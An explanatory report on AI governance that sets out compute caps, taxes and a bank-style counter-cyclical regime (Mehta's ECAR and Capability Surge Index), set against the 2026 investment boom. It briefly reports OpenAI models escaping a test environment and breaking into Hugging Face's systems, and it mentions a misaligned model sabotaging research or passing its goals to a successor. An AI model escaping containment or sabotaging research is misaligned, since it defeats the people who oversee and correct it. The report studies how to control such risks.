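# Limits on AI compute and deployment that tighten in booms and loosen in slumps

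## What a counter-cyclical brake on AI is, and which cycle it would follow

A counter-cyclical brake on artificial intelligence is a rule, tax or cap that slows the development or use of AI more when progress or spending surges and less when it slackens. The word "counter-cyclical" comes from economics, where it describes a policy that restrains a boom and eases in a slump. A pro-cyclical policy does the reverse, sometimes unintentionally. The Substack author felipecalerof observes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that willingness to pay a tax on AI rises over time, so the tax gradually loses its effect. By the same reasoning, a fixed-rate tax would restrain companies least at the height of a boom, when they are most eager to spend.

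Only a few authors have proposed anything close to a counter-cyclical brake on AI. Many more have proposed other kinds of brakes, which share most of the same parts.

### Compute, and where a brake can act

Most proposals act on compute, the computing power companies use to build and run AI systems. Engineers count it in chips or in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). As an example of a cap on one training run, felipecalerof gives 10^27 FLOP.

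AI developers use compute for training and inference. In training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. In inference, the finished model answers requests. Developers earn their money from inference for outside customers, called external inference. Research compute is what they use internally for experiments, generating data and training. The final training run of a new model takes only about a tenth of research compute, by felipecalerof's figure. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, so analysts also use a measure called effective compute, which adjusts for these improvements so that one unit gives the same capability at any date.

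A brake can act at several points between the chip factory and the customer. The earliest points are the supply of chips and the building of data centres. A limit there affects many kinds of AI at once, and felipecalerof objects that a moratorium on data centres would restrict deployment as much as research, and would also restrict specialised scientific systems such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold.

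A limit on research compute aims more narrowly at the work that produces the next model. One version, in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would require developers to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70%, on external inference, leaving at most 30% for everything else. The group, which writes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, wants auditors with extensive access inside the companies to check how the chips are used. A cap on single training runs is simpler to state, but if those runs use only about a tenth of research compute, it would leave the rest unrestricted, including the experiments that improve algorithms.

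A government can tax or ration deployment to customers, for example by charging per token, the unit of text companies use to measure and usually price AI use. This slows the spread of AI through the economy but does little about a dangerous model that its developer runs only in-house.

### The origin in bank regulation

The counter-cyclical idea comes from banking. Banks fund some of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to repay. Lending grows in good years, when nearly everyone looks creditworthy, and shrinks in bad years, when businesses need it most. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on international standards, called Basel III, that include a counter-cyclical capital buffer. Supervisors can require extra capital while credit is growing fast and lift the requirement in a downturn, so that banks can take losses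 and keep lending. The reference signal is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between a country's ratio of credit to national income and the trend in that ratio.

Mehta (2026) applies the device to AI in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. Safety requirements on developers would rise during a capability surge, a period when AI abilities improve faster than their recent trend, and ease in calmer times. A Capability Surge Index would replace the credit-to-GDP gap.

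Limits on compute differ from bank capital buffers in one important way. A bank that builds its buffer in a boom has capital to draw on in the slump, but a compute limit builds up no such reserve. Instead, it creates an overhang of progress in chips and algorithms that developers can use all at once when the limit ends, which speeds up AI development. Tightening the limit in a boom leaves something useful behind only if people use the time they gain for safety work or for preparing institutions. Mehta's version partly avoids this problem, since much of what he would have developers build up is testing and independent audit.

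Any design of this kind needs four parts:

- a signal, the quantity that somebody measures;
- a trigger, the value of the signal at which the rule changes;
- an instrument, the requirement, tax or cap that gets stricter;
- a release rule, which settles when and how far the instrument loosens again.

Bank regulators use the credit-to-GDP gap as the signal and the capital requirement as the instrument. They rely partly on judgement to decide when to raise the requirement and when to release it. Mehta calls this arrangement "guided discretion" and wants to copy it for AI. The authority must respond in public to the published gap, but it keeps the final say over the capital buffer.

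A counter-cyclical brake differs from similar policies mainly in its release rule, which determines when the limits loosen. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training models more capable than GPT-4. The letter did not tie the end of the pause to a slower pace of AI progress. A permanent fixed cap has no release rule. The instruments that felipecalerof prefers, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate or a tax with a variable rate, become counter-cyclical once they are tied to a signal that tightens them in a surge and loosens them afterwards.

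### The boom at the end of 2026

An investment boom, a period of fast-rising spending on chips and data centres, is under way. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the previous quarter and 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined spending plans for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October. *AI capex boom* (2026), a Business Standard editorial, gives similar figures from analysts of $207 billion for the quarter and nearly $750 billion for the year.

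Investors have started to ask what they will get for this spending. The four companies lost about $900 billion of market value after they reported those results, according to Business Standard, and the spending pushed cash flow at Google, Meta and Amazon below zero. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion. Spending that depends on outside money can stop quickly if investors change their minds, which is one reason to take the possibility of a slump seriously even in a record quarter.

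Developers' revenue has grown from almost nothing. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter alone it took in about $17 billion, against $10 billion at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which relies on an unnamed source for the OpenAI figure. The Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, so the comparison overstates Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's quarterly growth also slowed, from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, though at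 that rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

Companies do not report AI capabilities in their quarterly accounts. A common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. AI Futures Project suggests that a government could adjust its limits using an index of this type, ideally one that includes some private tests so that it is harder for companies to game.

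### Three cycles that can come apart

People usually use "the AI boom" to mean that capabilities are growing fast, investment is high, and businesses are adopting AI quickly. A brake has to follow one of these trends or a stated mixture of them. The choice matters mainly when the trends move in different directions, because it then determines whether the brake tightens or loosens.

Investment can slump while capability growth continues. Suppose the four big spenders halved their outlay in 2027, to about $365 billion. They would still be running their existing chips and adding new ones. If better algorithms also halved the compute that a given capability requires, effective compute would more than double over the year, assuming the companies retired fewer chips than they added. Weak demand could even help research, because a developer that loses customers can use its idle chips for experiments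 as long as it can pay for the electricity. A brake tied to investment would loosen during such a slump.

Investment seems to have grown faster than adoption in the autumn of 2026. The four companies' guidance implied $232 billion of spending in the fourth quarter, about 12% above the third. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). This is a rough example, because EconoTimes is a small outlet and OpenAI is only one company. OpenAI had also been cutting prices aggressively, so its customers may well have used more AI for the same money. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year to it at the end of September, up from just over 950 a year before, which doesn't look like stalling adoption. Revenue is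 a poor measure of use, and outsiders can't always establish even the revenue. In late September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but that same month the company was telling investors it was about $50 billion. The definitions may have differed, and a regulator relying on either number would have needed to know whether they did.

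AI adoption fell behind capabilities in the summer of 2026, when US government intervention temporarily kept most customers from using some existing models. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Adoption can also lag without government involvement. One of the OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, that July was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Mehta notes that developers often run their most capable versions internally before anyone outside sees them, and he aims his proposal at internal systems partly for that reason.

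In late November 2026, a rule that tracked capital spending would have been tightening sharply. One that tracked OpenAI's revenue would have stopped tightening, and one that tracked the share prices of the four big spenders would probably have been loosening since the end of October. None of these indicators measures how fast the models were improving.

Mehta and AI Futures Project both choose to track capabilities, which fits because they worry mostly about what a very capable model might do or let people do. For mass unemployment, felipecalerof focuses on deployment, because displacement depends on how intensively businesses use powerful systems. He proposes a separate tax on deployment that applies according to a model's capability. Such a tax would naturally follow the adoption cycle. Investment is the easiest signal to read, since listed companies publish it every quarter, but it is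 probably the worst guide to either danger.

### The call for tools, and what governments have done

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", pressing for some kind of brake to be prepared. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 soon afterwards, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi, which reprints the letter. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. A tally that thezvi cites puts the signatories at roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

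The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need the option to buy time, but competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They asked the US government to back "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing frontier AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, and they did not specify an instrument, a signal, a trigger or a release rule.

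Nolan calls the letter's wording "slightly vague". The vagueness looks deliberate and sensible to thezvi, because people could sign without agreeing on whether or when a slowdown will be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the letter understated the danger. The letter is evidence that many insiders want a brake available, but it doesn't support any particular design. AI Futures Project reads "pacing" as controlling when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Both a fixed timetable and a counter-cyclical rule would fit that definition.

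In July 2026, Mehta compared six mechanisms of bank regulation with existing AI rules and found no current counterpart to the counter-cyclical one. He is proposing the mechanism himself, so he has some reason to see a gap, but the closest example, the American restrictions of that summer, tends to support his finding. Officials restricted deployment in response to what the models could do, and in Anthropic's case access later returned. But they acted model by model and, in Nolan's description, with few rules or transparency. A counter-cyclical brake would instead respond to how fast the whole field was moving.

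## The case for safety requirements that rise with the speed of AI progress

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for tools without naming any. In his paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, Mehta describes one in some detail, which he calls a macro-prudential early warning and response system. In finance, macro-prudential rules protect the system as a whole, for instance when every bank is lending too freely at once, whereas prudential rules keep a single bank sound. Mehta's version covers the AI systems that developers run in-house for research, testing and production, and its strictest rules apply only to the leading developers and major compute providers.

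The system has two layers. In the reporting layer, companies report dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which passes each report to specialists who can prepare defences. In the control layer, a public coordinator sets safety requirements for each company and raises them when the whole sector speeds up. None of these requirements caps compute. A company under the strictest requirements could keep buying chips and training models, but it would have to isolate its internal systems, let outsiders audit them and stop giving them new users and tools.

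### From single models to the whole sector

Developers' own safety rules mostly deal with one model at a time. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists the promises that recur in these rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include testing each model at stated times and halting its development or deployment if a dangerous capability appears before adequate safeguards do. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, would instead regulate large developers as whole companies, as supervisors do with banks.

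Mehta thinks neither level is enough, because some risks build up across companies. Developers hire each other's staff and use similar model designs, overlapping training data, and the same cloud providers and test suites. A weakness in one company's models may therefore exist in the others, and no company can see this on its own. His coordinator would get an alarm if, for example, the same trick for bypassing safeguards worked at two companies within one reporting period, or if several companies crossed the same danger threshold at about the same time. Bank regulators watch loans between banks for a similar reason. Mehta concedes that regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure such links, and that nobody yet collects the equivalent data for AI.

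Competition seems to loosen voluntary safeguards when progress is fast, which makes them pro-cyclical. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026) that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". One company's decision and one critic's opinion, both from the same surge, are weak evidence for a general pattern, but the mechanism is plausible. A developer loses most by stopping to test when its rivals are moving fastest, and a requirement that rises for everyone at once reduces that loss.

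### Three measures for one system

Mehta needs a way to say how strict the rules should be for a particular AI system, and he builds it from three measures. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage the system could do, its "blast radius":

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used in training. A (autonomy) scores how far the system can act without a person, and R (reach) scores how many people and other systems it can affect. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most extreme system in the sector. The result is in "weighted FLOP". Because the formula multiplies its factors, a huge model in a sealed test environment scores close to zero.

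Evaluators would give a best estimate and a range for autonomy and for reach, and the coordinator would use the upper end of each range. A company that reveals little would get a wide range and therefore a stricter requirement.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly people have tested the system. Red-teamers attack a system on purpose to find out how it fails. Mehta multiplies each team's hours by its independence from the developer and by the depth of access it had, then adds up the teams:

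CRTH = Σ (hours × independence × access)

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures how consistently the system behaves safely across a standing set of tests, including some under unfamiliar conditions. ECAR determines the system's tier, and each tier has a minimum for CRTH and ARS. If either is below its minimum, the controls tighten.

### How the measures work on an invented model

Mehta works through a hypothetical "Model X", a research agent that about 400 researchers use inside one large developer. Its training took 3×10^26 FLOP. It has many tools, a lasting memory and the ability to work on long tasks, but it may not deploy code by itself, so it gets 0.70 for autonomy. Its reach is 0.15. Only employees use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's live products. The point estimate is

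3×10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15×10^25 weighted FLOP.

The company has disclosed only part of what the agent's tools can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Those values give an ECAR of about 6.4×10^25. The top tier starts at 5×10^25, so Model X is in the top tier by this cautious figure but not by the point estimate.

Mehta concludes that partial disclosure pushed the model into the strictest tier, which seems slightly off by his own numbers. Even if the company disclosed everything about its tools and evaluators settled on exactly 0.70 for autonomy, the cautious figure would still be 5.25×10^25, just inside the top tier. Uncertainty about reach contributes more to the model's placement there, and the company would have to resolve that too to reach a lower tier.

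Three teams have tested the model:

| Team | Raw hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The floor for the top tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X falls well short, although its developer's own team alone put in more than 1,000 raw hours. It also misses the floor for robustness, with 0.62 against 0.75. It reliably refuses harmful requests in fixed tests, but less reliably in long tasks under changed conditions. Four controls follow:

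- The company must isolate the model from the network, except for an approved list of places it may write to.
- The model loses its access to the software pipeline until an independent audit is complete.
- The company may not give it more users or more tools.
- Independent evaluators must test it further before the coordinator reconsiders its tier.

Mehta invented all the thresholds for illustration and wants a pilot to set real ones. The paper contains no experiments.

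The example also shows how much the design relies on having enough evaluators. Model X needs another 412 weighted hours. At the table's weights, that means 1,030 more hours from the national institute, about thirteen times what it has spent so far, or about 840 from the contractor. In a surge, several companies would need such hours at once, and each would stay restricted while it waited. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a related weakness in another American proposal, which requires a federal evaluation before each release but lets developers go ahead if the evaluators miss a deadline. That requirement works only if the evaluators have enough capacity to meet the deadline. Without a deadline, a shortage of testers would instead make the restrictions in Mehta's version much stricter than anyone had decided they should be.

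### The index that makes it counter-cyclical

Everything in the example depends on Model X alone. The Capability Surge Index adds the state of the sector. It starts from the total ECAR of the frontier systems at all the designated companies, which the coordinator tracks over a trailing window of fixed length. When the index climbs, the coordinator can raise the buffers for everyone. If it raised the floor for red-team hours from 1,000 to 1,500 (illustrative figures, not Mehta's), Model X's shortfall would grow from 412 hours to 912, even though the model had not changed.

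A trailing window smooths out single releases, so a company gains little by timing a launch around a measurement date. But it responds slowly, and Mehta estimates that AI's capability cycles last weeks to quarters, compared with several years for credit cycles. He therefore adds two faster inputs: a record of which companies have crossed danger thresholds that the authorities declared in advance, and the slope of scores on standard tests of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. A threshold crossing is a single event, so it gives the coordinator grounds to tighten without waiting for the average to move.

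Mehta writes in his summary that faster scaling "automatically triggers" stronger safeguards. This seems to contradict the "guided discretion" he borrows from bank regulators, but the two are compatible if they apply at different levels. A company moves into a higher tier by formula when its own ECAR grows. Officials use judgement for the sector-wide setting, because the index can't distinguish a real acceleration from companies racing each other or from an idea spreading between them. Mehta replies that the credit-to-GDP gap doesn't distinguish a dangerous credit boom from healthy financial growth either. The index only has to prompt officials to explain themselves publicly, so the design's success depends on whether they are willing to act.

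### Why loosen in a plateau

A permanent ratchet, in which requirements only rise, would be simpler and seems safer, but Mehta argues against it mainly on political grounds. He expects rules that visibly relax in calm periods to survive changes of government better than rules that never relax. He has some reason to worry about survival, since President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025 and replaced it with a deregulatory one. Mehta also argues that companies find it harder to plan releases around a moving threshold than around a fixed one.

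Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, gives reasons to fear loosening safeguards in a slump. During a plateau, politicians relax, industry presses them to cut safeguards, and earlier warnings look like false alarms. Meanwhile, chips keep getting cheaper, which adds to the overhang, and businesses keep building AI into their work, so new models spread quickly once progress resumes. Leicht asks readers to imagine today's language models arriving when compute was a hundred times cheaper.

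The same thing could happen inside a developer. If the coordinator gave Model X back its access to the software pipeline during a quiet year, engineers would build their work around it. By the next surge, removing that access would disrupt live products, and the company would have a strong case for an exemption. Leicht's remedy is to build up the government's expertise and means of monitoring AI. This fits with much of Mehta's plan, because his political argument works as well if the coordinator lowers the testing floors in a plateau but keeps the reporting duties and the evaluators. Restoring internal agents' permissions looks like the riskiest relaxation. Neither author has evidence from an actual plateau under such rules.

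### A rise that every company shares

A weakness of the index is that Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the sector's frontier. Model X gets 0.70 because it has fewer permissions than the most autonomous system, which by definition gets 1. If all developers let their agents deploy code without approval, every system's score could stay the same, and total ECAR would not change even though every company had become more exposed. The compute factor doesn't have this problem because it is measured in absolute units.

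Relative scores can even loosen the rules for a company that has changed nothing. Suppose a rival's new agent moves the frontier so far that Model X's autonomy falls from 0.70 to 0.50 and the top of its range from 0.85 to 0.65. Its cautious ECAR drops to about 4.9×10^25, and it leaves the top tier. (This calculation is an illustration that uses Mehta's thresholds and assumes that evaluators update their scores as the frontier moves.)

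The two faster inputs partly fix this problem. A danger threshold has a fixed pass mark and a standard set of tasks has a fixed scale, so both register an improvement that all companies share. But a threshold provides no new information once every company has passed it, so somebody has to keep declaring new ones, and a set of tasks stops showing progress when models get nearly everything right. More importantly, both inputs measure what models can do, while much of the autonomy score concerns what companies allow them to do. If every developer gave its agents the same new permissions in the same quarter, neither input would change.

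A fixed baseline would solve most of the problem. Evaluators could score autonomy against the frontier of a set date, such as January 2026, and let the score rise above 1, just as statisticians compare prices with those of a base year. Mehta already proposes standard tables for assigning the scores, which could work if they described permissions in absolute terms.

Bank supervisors have used both relative and fixed measures. American rules set an extra capital charge for the eight US banks classed as globally systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could spread through the world's financial system. Regulators score these banks by two methods, one of which is relative, according to *G-Sib capital surcharge*. For banks' own use of AI, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor, issued a scheme in November 2026 that sorts systems into four tiers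 by their autonomy and their possible effect on customers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), a system with significant autonomy that could affect customers or their money belongs in the most critical tier. Its tier would not depend on how many other banks ran such a system. The scheme guides examiners but sets no enforceable standard, and four tiers are too coarse for an index, but the tiers don't change as the technology advances.

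The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a further problem with reach. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. An evaluator who scored such a system beforehand would probably have given it a very low reach because it was supposed to be in a sealed environment. With the compute of Model X, full autonomy and a reach of 0.02, its ECAR would have been 6×10^24, about an eighth of the top tier's threshold. The formula gives isolated systems lower scores, which is sensible as long as the isolation holds. If a model is good at breaking into computers, evaluators would have to score the reach it could gain for itself.

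### Gaming the measures and racing ahead of them

Mehta calls gaming the most structurally important way his system could fail. Banks have the same incentive to game their capital rules. Many use their own models to calculate how risky their loans are, and they have chosen assumptions that make the risk look smaller because that lowers their capital requirement. In response, regulators set a floor at 72.5% of the figure from a standard method, so a bank that calculates 50 where the standard method gives 100 must use 72.5.

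The counterparts he proposes for AI are the standard scoring tables, publication of the company's own ECAR next to the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for false reports. Using both measures also makes gaming somewhat harder, because a developer that tests less to avoid a high ECAR ends up with a low CRTH, which tightens the controls too. This protects the amount of testing better than its quality, because CRTH counts a thousand hours of routine prompts from an independent team the same as a thousand hours of inventive attacks.

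A threshold can also speed up the behaviour it is meant to restrain. If developers know that stricter rules follow a certain milestone, they may hurry to pass it first or conceal that they have reached it, much as buyers stock up before other restrictions. Mehta proposes trailing measures, small and predictable steps instead of sudden jumps, a role for developers in setting the thresholds, and strong audits. Trailing measures help because a company that rushes past a milestone still faces the requirement later.

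These remedies conflict with other parts of the design. A danger threshold that the authorities declare in advance can tighten the rules at once, which is the sort of sudden jump he warns about. He also likes moving thresholds because companies can't easily plan around them, and that is hard to combine with predictable steps. A workable compromise might keep the sudden triggers for a few severe dangers, with heavy penalties for concealment, and change the other rules gradually.

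Because the index is sector-wide, a leader that scales up fast also raises the minimum testing required of its slower rivals, and it may find that burden easier to carry than they do. The tiers reduce this problem, since the leader's own ECAR puts it under the strictest rules. Mehta worries more generally that only large companies can afford heavy compliance, and he suggests lighter duties and free compliance tools for small developers. He also expects work to move to countries without such rules unless at least the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction agree on a common minimum.

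### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

Mehta concedes that AI differs from banking in several ways. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus capital, so an auditor can check one side of the balance sheet against the other, but no such identity holds for AI capability. Lenders also charge a bank more when it takes on too much risk, often before the regulator has noticed anything, while no market continuously reprices the danger of an AI developer's internal systems. And when banks' buffers fail, a central bank can lend them money as the lender of last resort, but nothing comparable could undo the spread of a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Mehta takes this last difference as a reason to be more careful beforehand. It is also a reason to doubt that buffers modeled on banking would be large enough, since they are designed on the assumption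 that a rescue is possible.

He then raises the harshest objection himself, that the ratios and tiers might import "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make them work in banking, and so give false assurance. He answers that he is borrowing the function of bank rules, not their form, and that pilot exercises would test and correct the measures. Those exercises would simulate a stolen model or a sudden surge at several companies and record how quickly officials sorted the reports and acted on them. This could show whether the reporting works, but it could hardly show that a system with an ECAR of 6×10^25 is twice as dangerous as one with 3×10^25. The tiers depend on that kind of comparison.

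*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) raises a different doubt about applying macro-prudential tools to AI. These tools guard against failures of coordination among people, but AI agents interacting with one another can cause failures that no person intended. Mehta's alarms for shared weaknesses partly address this problem, but his index does not, because it sums individual companies' scores and so can't capture what happens when their systems interact.

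### Reception and the nearest official plans

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Mehta's paper by late November 2026, so these objections come from his own text, related work and the arithmetic. Officials in Washington have meanwhile considered a different idea from finance. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a plan, under White House review in July, for a body like FINRA, through which American securities brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. In Thomas's version, the rules would bind all frontier developers and cover models they use only internally, but would not vary with the pace of progress. Thomas also finds multi-agency committees, such as the one that monitors American financial stability, cumbersome. This is a reason not to copy that part of bank regulation.

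The two designs could work together. Thomas would use a levy on compute providers to pay engineers around $1 million a year. A body with that budget could supply the evaluators Mehta's system would need in a surge. Mehta would put the reporting office and the evaluators in the US Commerce Department, but he acknowledges the objection that the agency he has in mind is not inclined to enforce much at present.

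The American commitments are voluntary for now. Six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September and promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the government's new AI task force, said in October that it was considering mandatory incident reporting. The task force's recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. Clayton has also pointed to the risk-management models of the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. OpenAI reported the July escape to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

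Incident reports would give Mehta's clearinghouse some useful data, but not enough to calculate his index. Developers would also have to disclose the training compute, permissions and users of their internal systems, even when there had been no incident.

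## The case for adjustable limits on developers' research compute

Mehta's system does not cap compute, but other authors would limit it directly. They would set the limit mainly by how close models are to being dangerous and how well people have prepared for them, so a quiet year alone would not justify loosening it.

Two proposals develop this idea in some detail, but nobody has tried either one. felipecalerof published his in June 2026, before the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. AI Futures Project wrote its proposal in about a week after the letter appeared and presents it as ideas for discussion, not a finished plan.

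### Time where it is worth most

felipecalerof's argument rests on what he calls a "critical window", a range of capabilities just short of serious danger, where preparation does the most good. Long before that point, safety researchers have to guess what dangerous models will be like. Inside the window they can experiment on models that come close, deliberately build flawed ones to study, and use capable AI to speed up their own work. Other risks have other windows. For unemployment, it may open when AI starts to displace workers and politicians become willing to act.

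A slowdown is therefore useful mostly if it overlaps with the window. Suppose, for illustration, that models would enter the window in January 2028 and leave it a year later. A six-month pause in early 2027 would delay both dates by six months, but the window would still last a year, or slightly less because of the overhang. Halving the speed of progress from January 2028 would stretch the window to two years.

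Nobody can be sure where the window starts, even from inside it. felipecalerof sees this as a reason to prefer limits that officials can adjust as they learn more over a single pause that they would have to time correctly. The window can also move upwards. After a long time at one level of capability, researchers will have learned most of what they can from those models and will need slightly better ones to make further progress.

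Spending longer in the window also has drawbacks, because it gives thieves more time to steal a dangerous model and other developers more time to catch up. felipecalerof thinks that staying there without doing useful work could be worse than not slowing down at all. He still thinks a complete pause could make sense in some cases, such as when the harm would arrive abruptly and without good warning signs.

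### A cap, a tax below it and a backstop

felipecalerof would restrict research compute in three layers. A hard cap would limit how much each company may use for research and development in a year. Below the cap, a progressive tax would make each additional unit more expensive, starting high enough to spare small developers. A separate cap would limit the size of any single training run.

For example, the yearly cap might be 10^28 FLOP, the tax might start at 5×10^27 FLOP, and the largest permitted training run might be 10^27 FLOP. Without the limit on single runs, a company could give up its experiments and put the whole year's allowance into one run ten times as large. That limit also works sooner, because the size of a run directly affects the next model. Restricting research slows the discovery of better algorithms, which pays off over years.

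A company could earn a higher cap by getting approval for a safety case, which is a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. The prospect of more compute would be an attractive incentive to do safety research, but requiring approval would bring back a problem that felipecalerof hoped to avoid. He prefers general limits to detailed safety regulation partly because experts disagree so much about what the danger is and what would count as enough protection. They would disagree about the same things every time a company applied for a higher cap.

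Company-level caps also restrain only the companies that reach them. Companies below the cap can keep growing until several developers have reached it, which makes some risks worse. felipecalerof mentions a field-wide cap as a possible remedy, since companies also learn from each other's published research.

Central authorities decide slowly compared with the speed of AI progress, so felipecalerof suggests two ways to adjust the limits without a new decision each time, but doesn't choose between them. One is an automatic circuit-breaker, which tightens the limits when a measurement crosses a threshold. The measurement could be the share of its compute that a company uses to run AI on its own research, the amount by which AI multiplies its researchers' productivity, or the growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other is a schedule that officials publish in advance, based on their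 forecasts of AI progress. The limits would tighten or loosen on that schedule unless someone overrode it.

A schedule keeps working when officials are deadlocked, but it depends on an accurate forecast. If progress outpaces the forecast, the limits will be too loose when models are closer to being dangerous than anyone expected. A circuit-breaker handles that case better, but it is much less useful for loosening limits, because the measurements that trigger it don't show whether anyone has prepared. Officials could combine the two by following the schedule in ordinary times, letting the circuit-breaker tighten the limits at once, and requiring a deliberate decision to loosen them again.

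### Minimum shares for customers and for safety

AI Futures Project would start with a pause, as a stopgap, because it is the simplest measure to enforce. The government would require companies to spend 100% of their compute on external inference. They could go on selling access to existing models but could not train new ones, and any chips not needed for customers' requests would stand idle. Companies could get around some of this by generating training data before the pause and using it afterwards, and their engineers could still find more efficient ways to run models.

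To let training resume, the government would lower the minimum for external inference to about 70% and add a minimum of about 25% for safety research that companies publish. That would leave about 5% for making models more capable. As the government learned to measure capabilities well, it would adjust the two minimums.

The publishing requirement is there because much research advances both safety and capabilities, which makes the two hard to tell apart. If a company used its safety share to build better models, it would pay for the chips and then hand the results to its competitors. But a company would also avoid testing safety ideas on its best production code if it had to reveal that code, so researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold particular details. The group would begin with a safety share of 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities,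 and raise it towards 25% only if it produced safety results without too much capability progress.

A minimum share works differently from felipecalerof's yearly cap when a company grows or shrinks. Unless officials keep adjusting it, a minimum share is pro-cyclical with respect to sales, allowing more research in a commercial boom and less in a slump. With a 70% minimum for external inference, a company that sells 700 units of compute may use 300 internally. If it doubles its chips and its sales, it may also double its research to 600 units, and officials would have to raise the minimum to 85% to keep research at 300. If its customers instead cut back to 420 units, it may use only 180 internally. (The figures are illustrative and assume that idle chips don't count.)

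### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

As an alternative to the minimum shares, AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. Customers would then usually get a new model before the developer's own researchers could work with it. The delay would also postpone a misaligned model's chance to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

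The more new models speed up AI research, the more a nine-month lag slows it down. The rule therefore matters most if the people who worry about self-improving AI are right. If new models hardly help, the lag has little effect, so sceptics have less reason to object.

Readers who commented on AI Futures Project's proposal found two problems with it. Capabilities might build up without real-world feedback on whether the models are aligned, and the end of training is hard to define. Developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training run, so the rule would need to specify whether each adjustment restarts the nine months. If each one did, companies could hardly fix a fault in an old research model, but otherwise they could keep improving one indefinitely.

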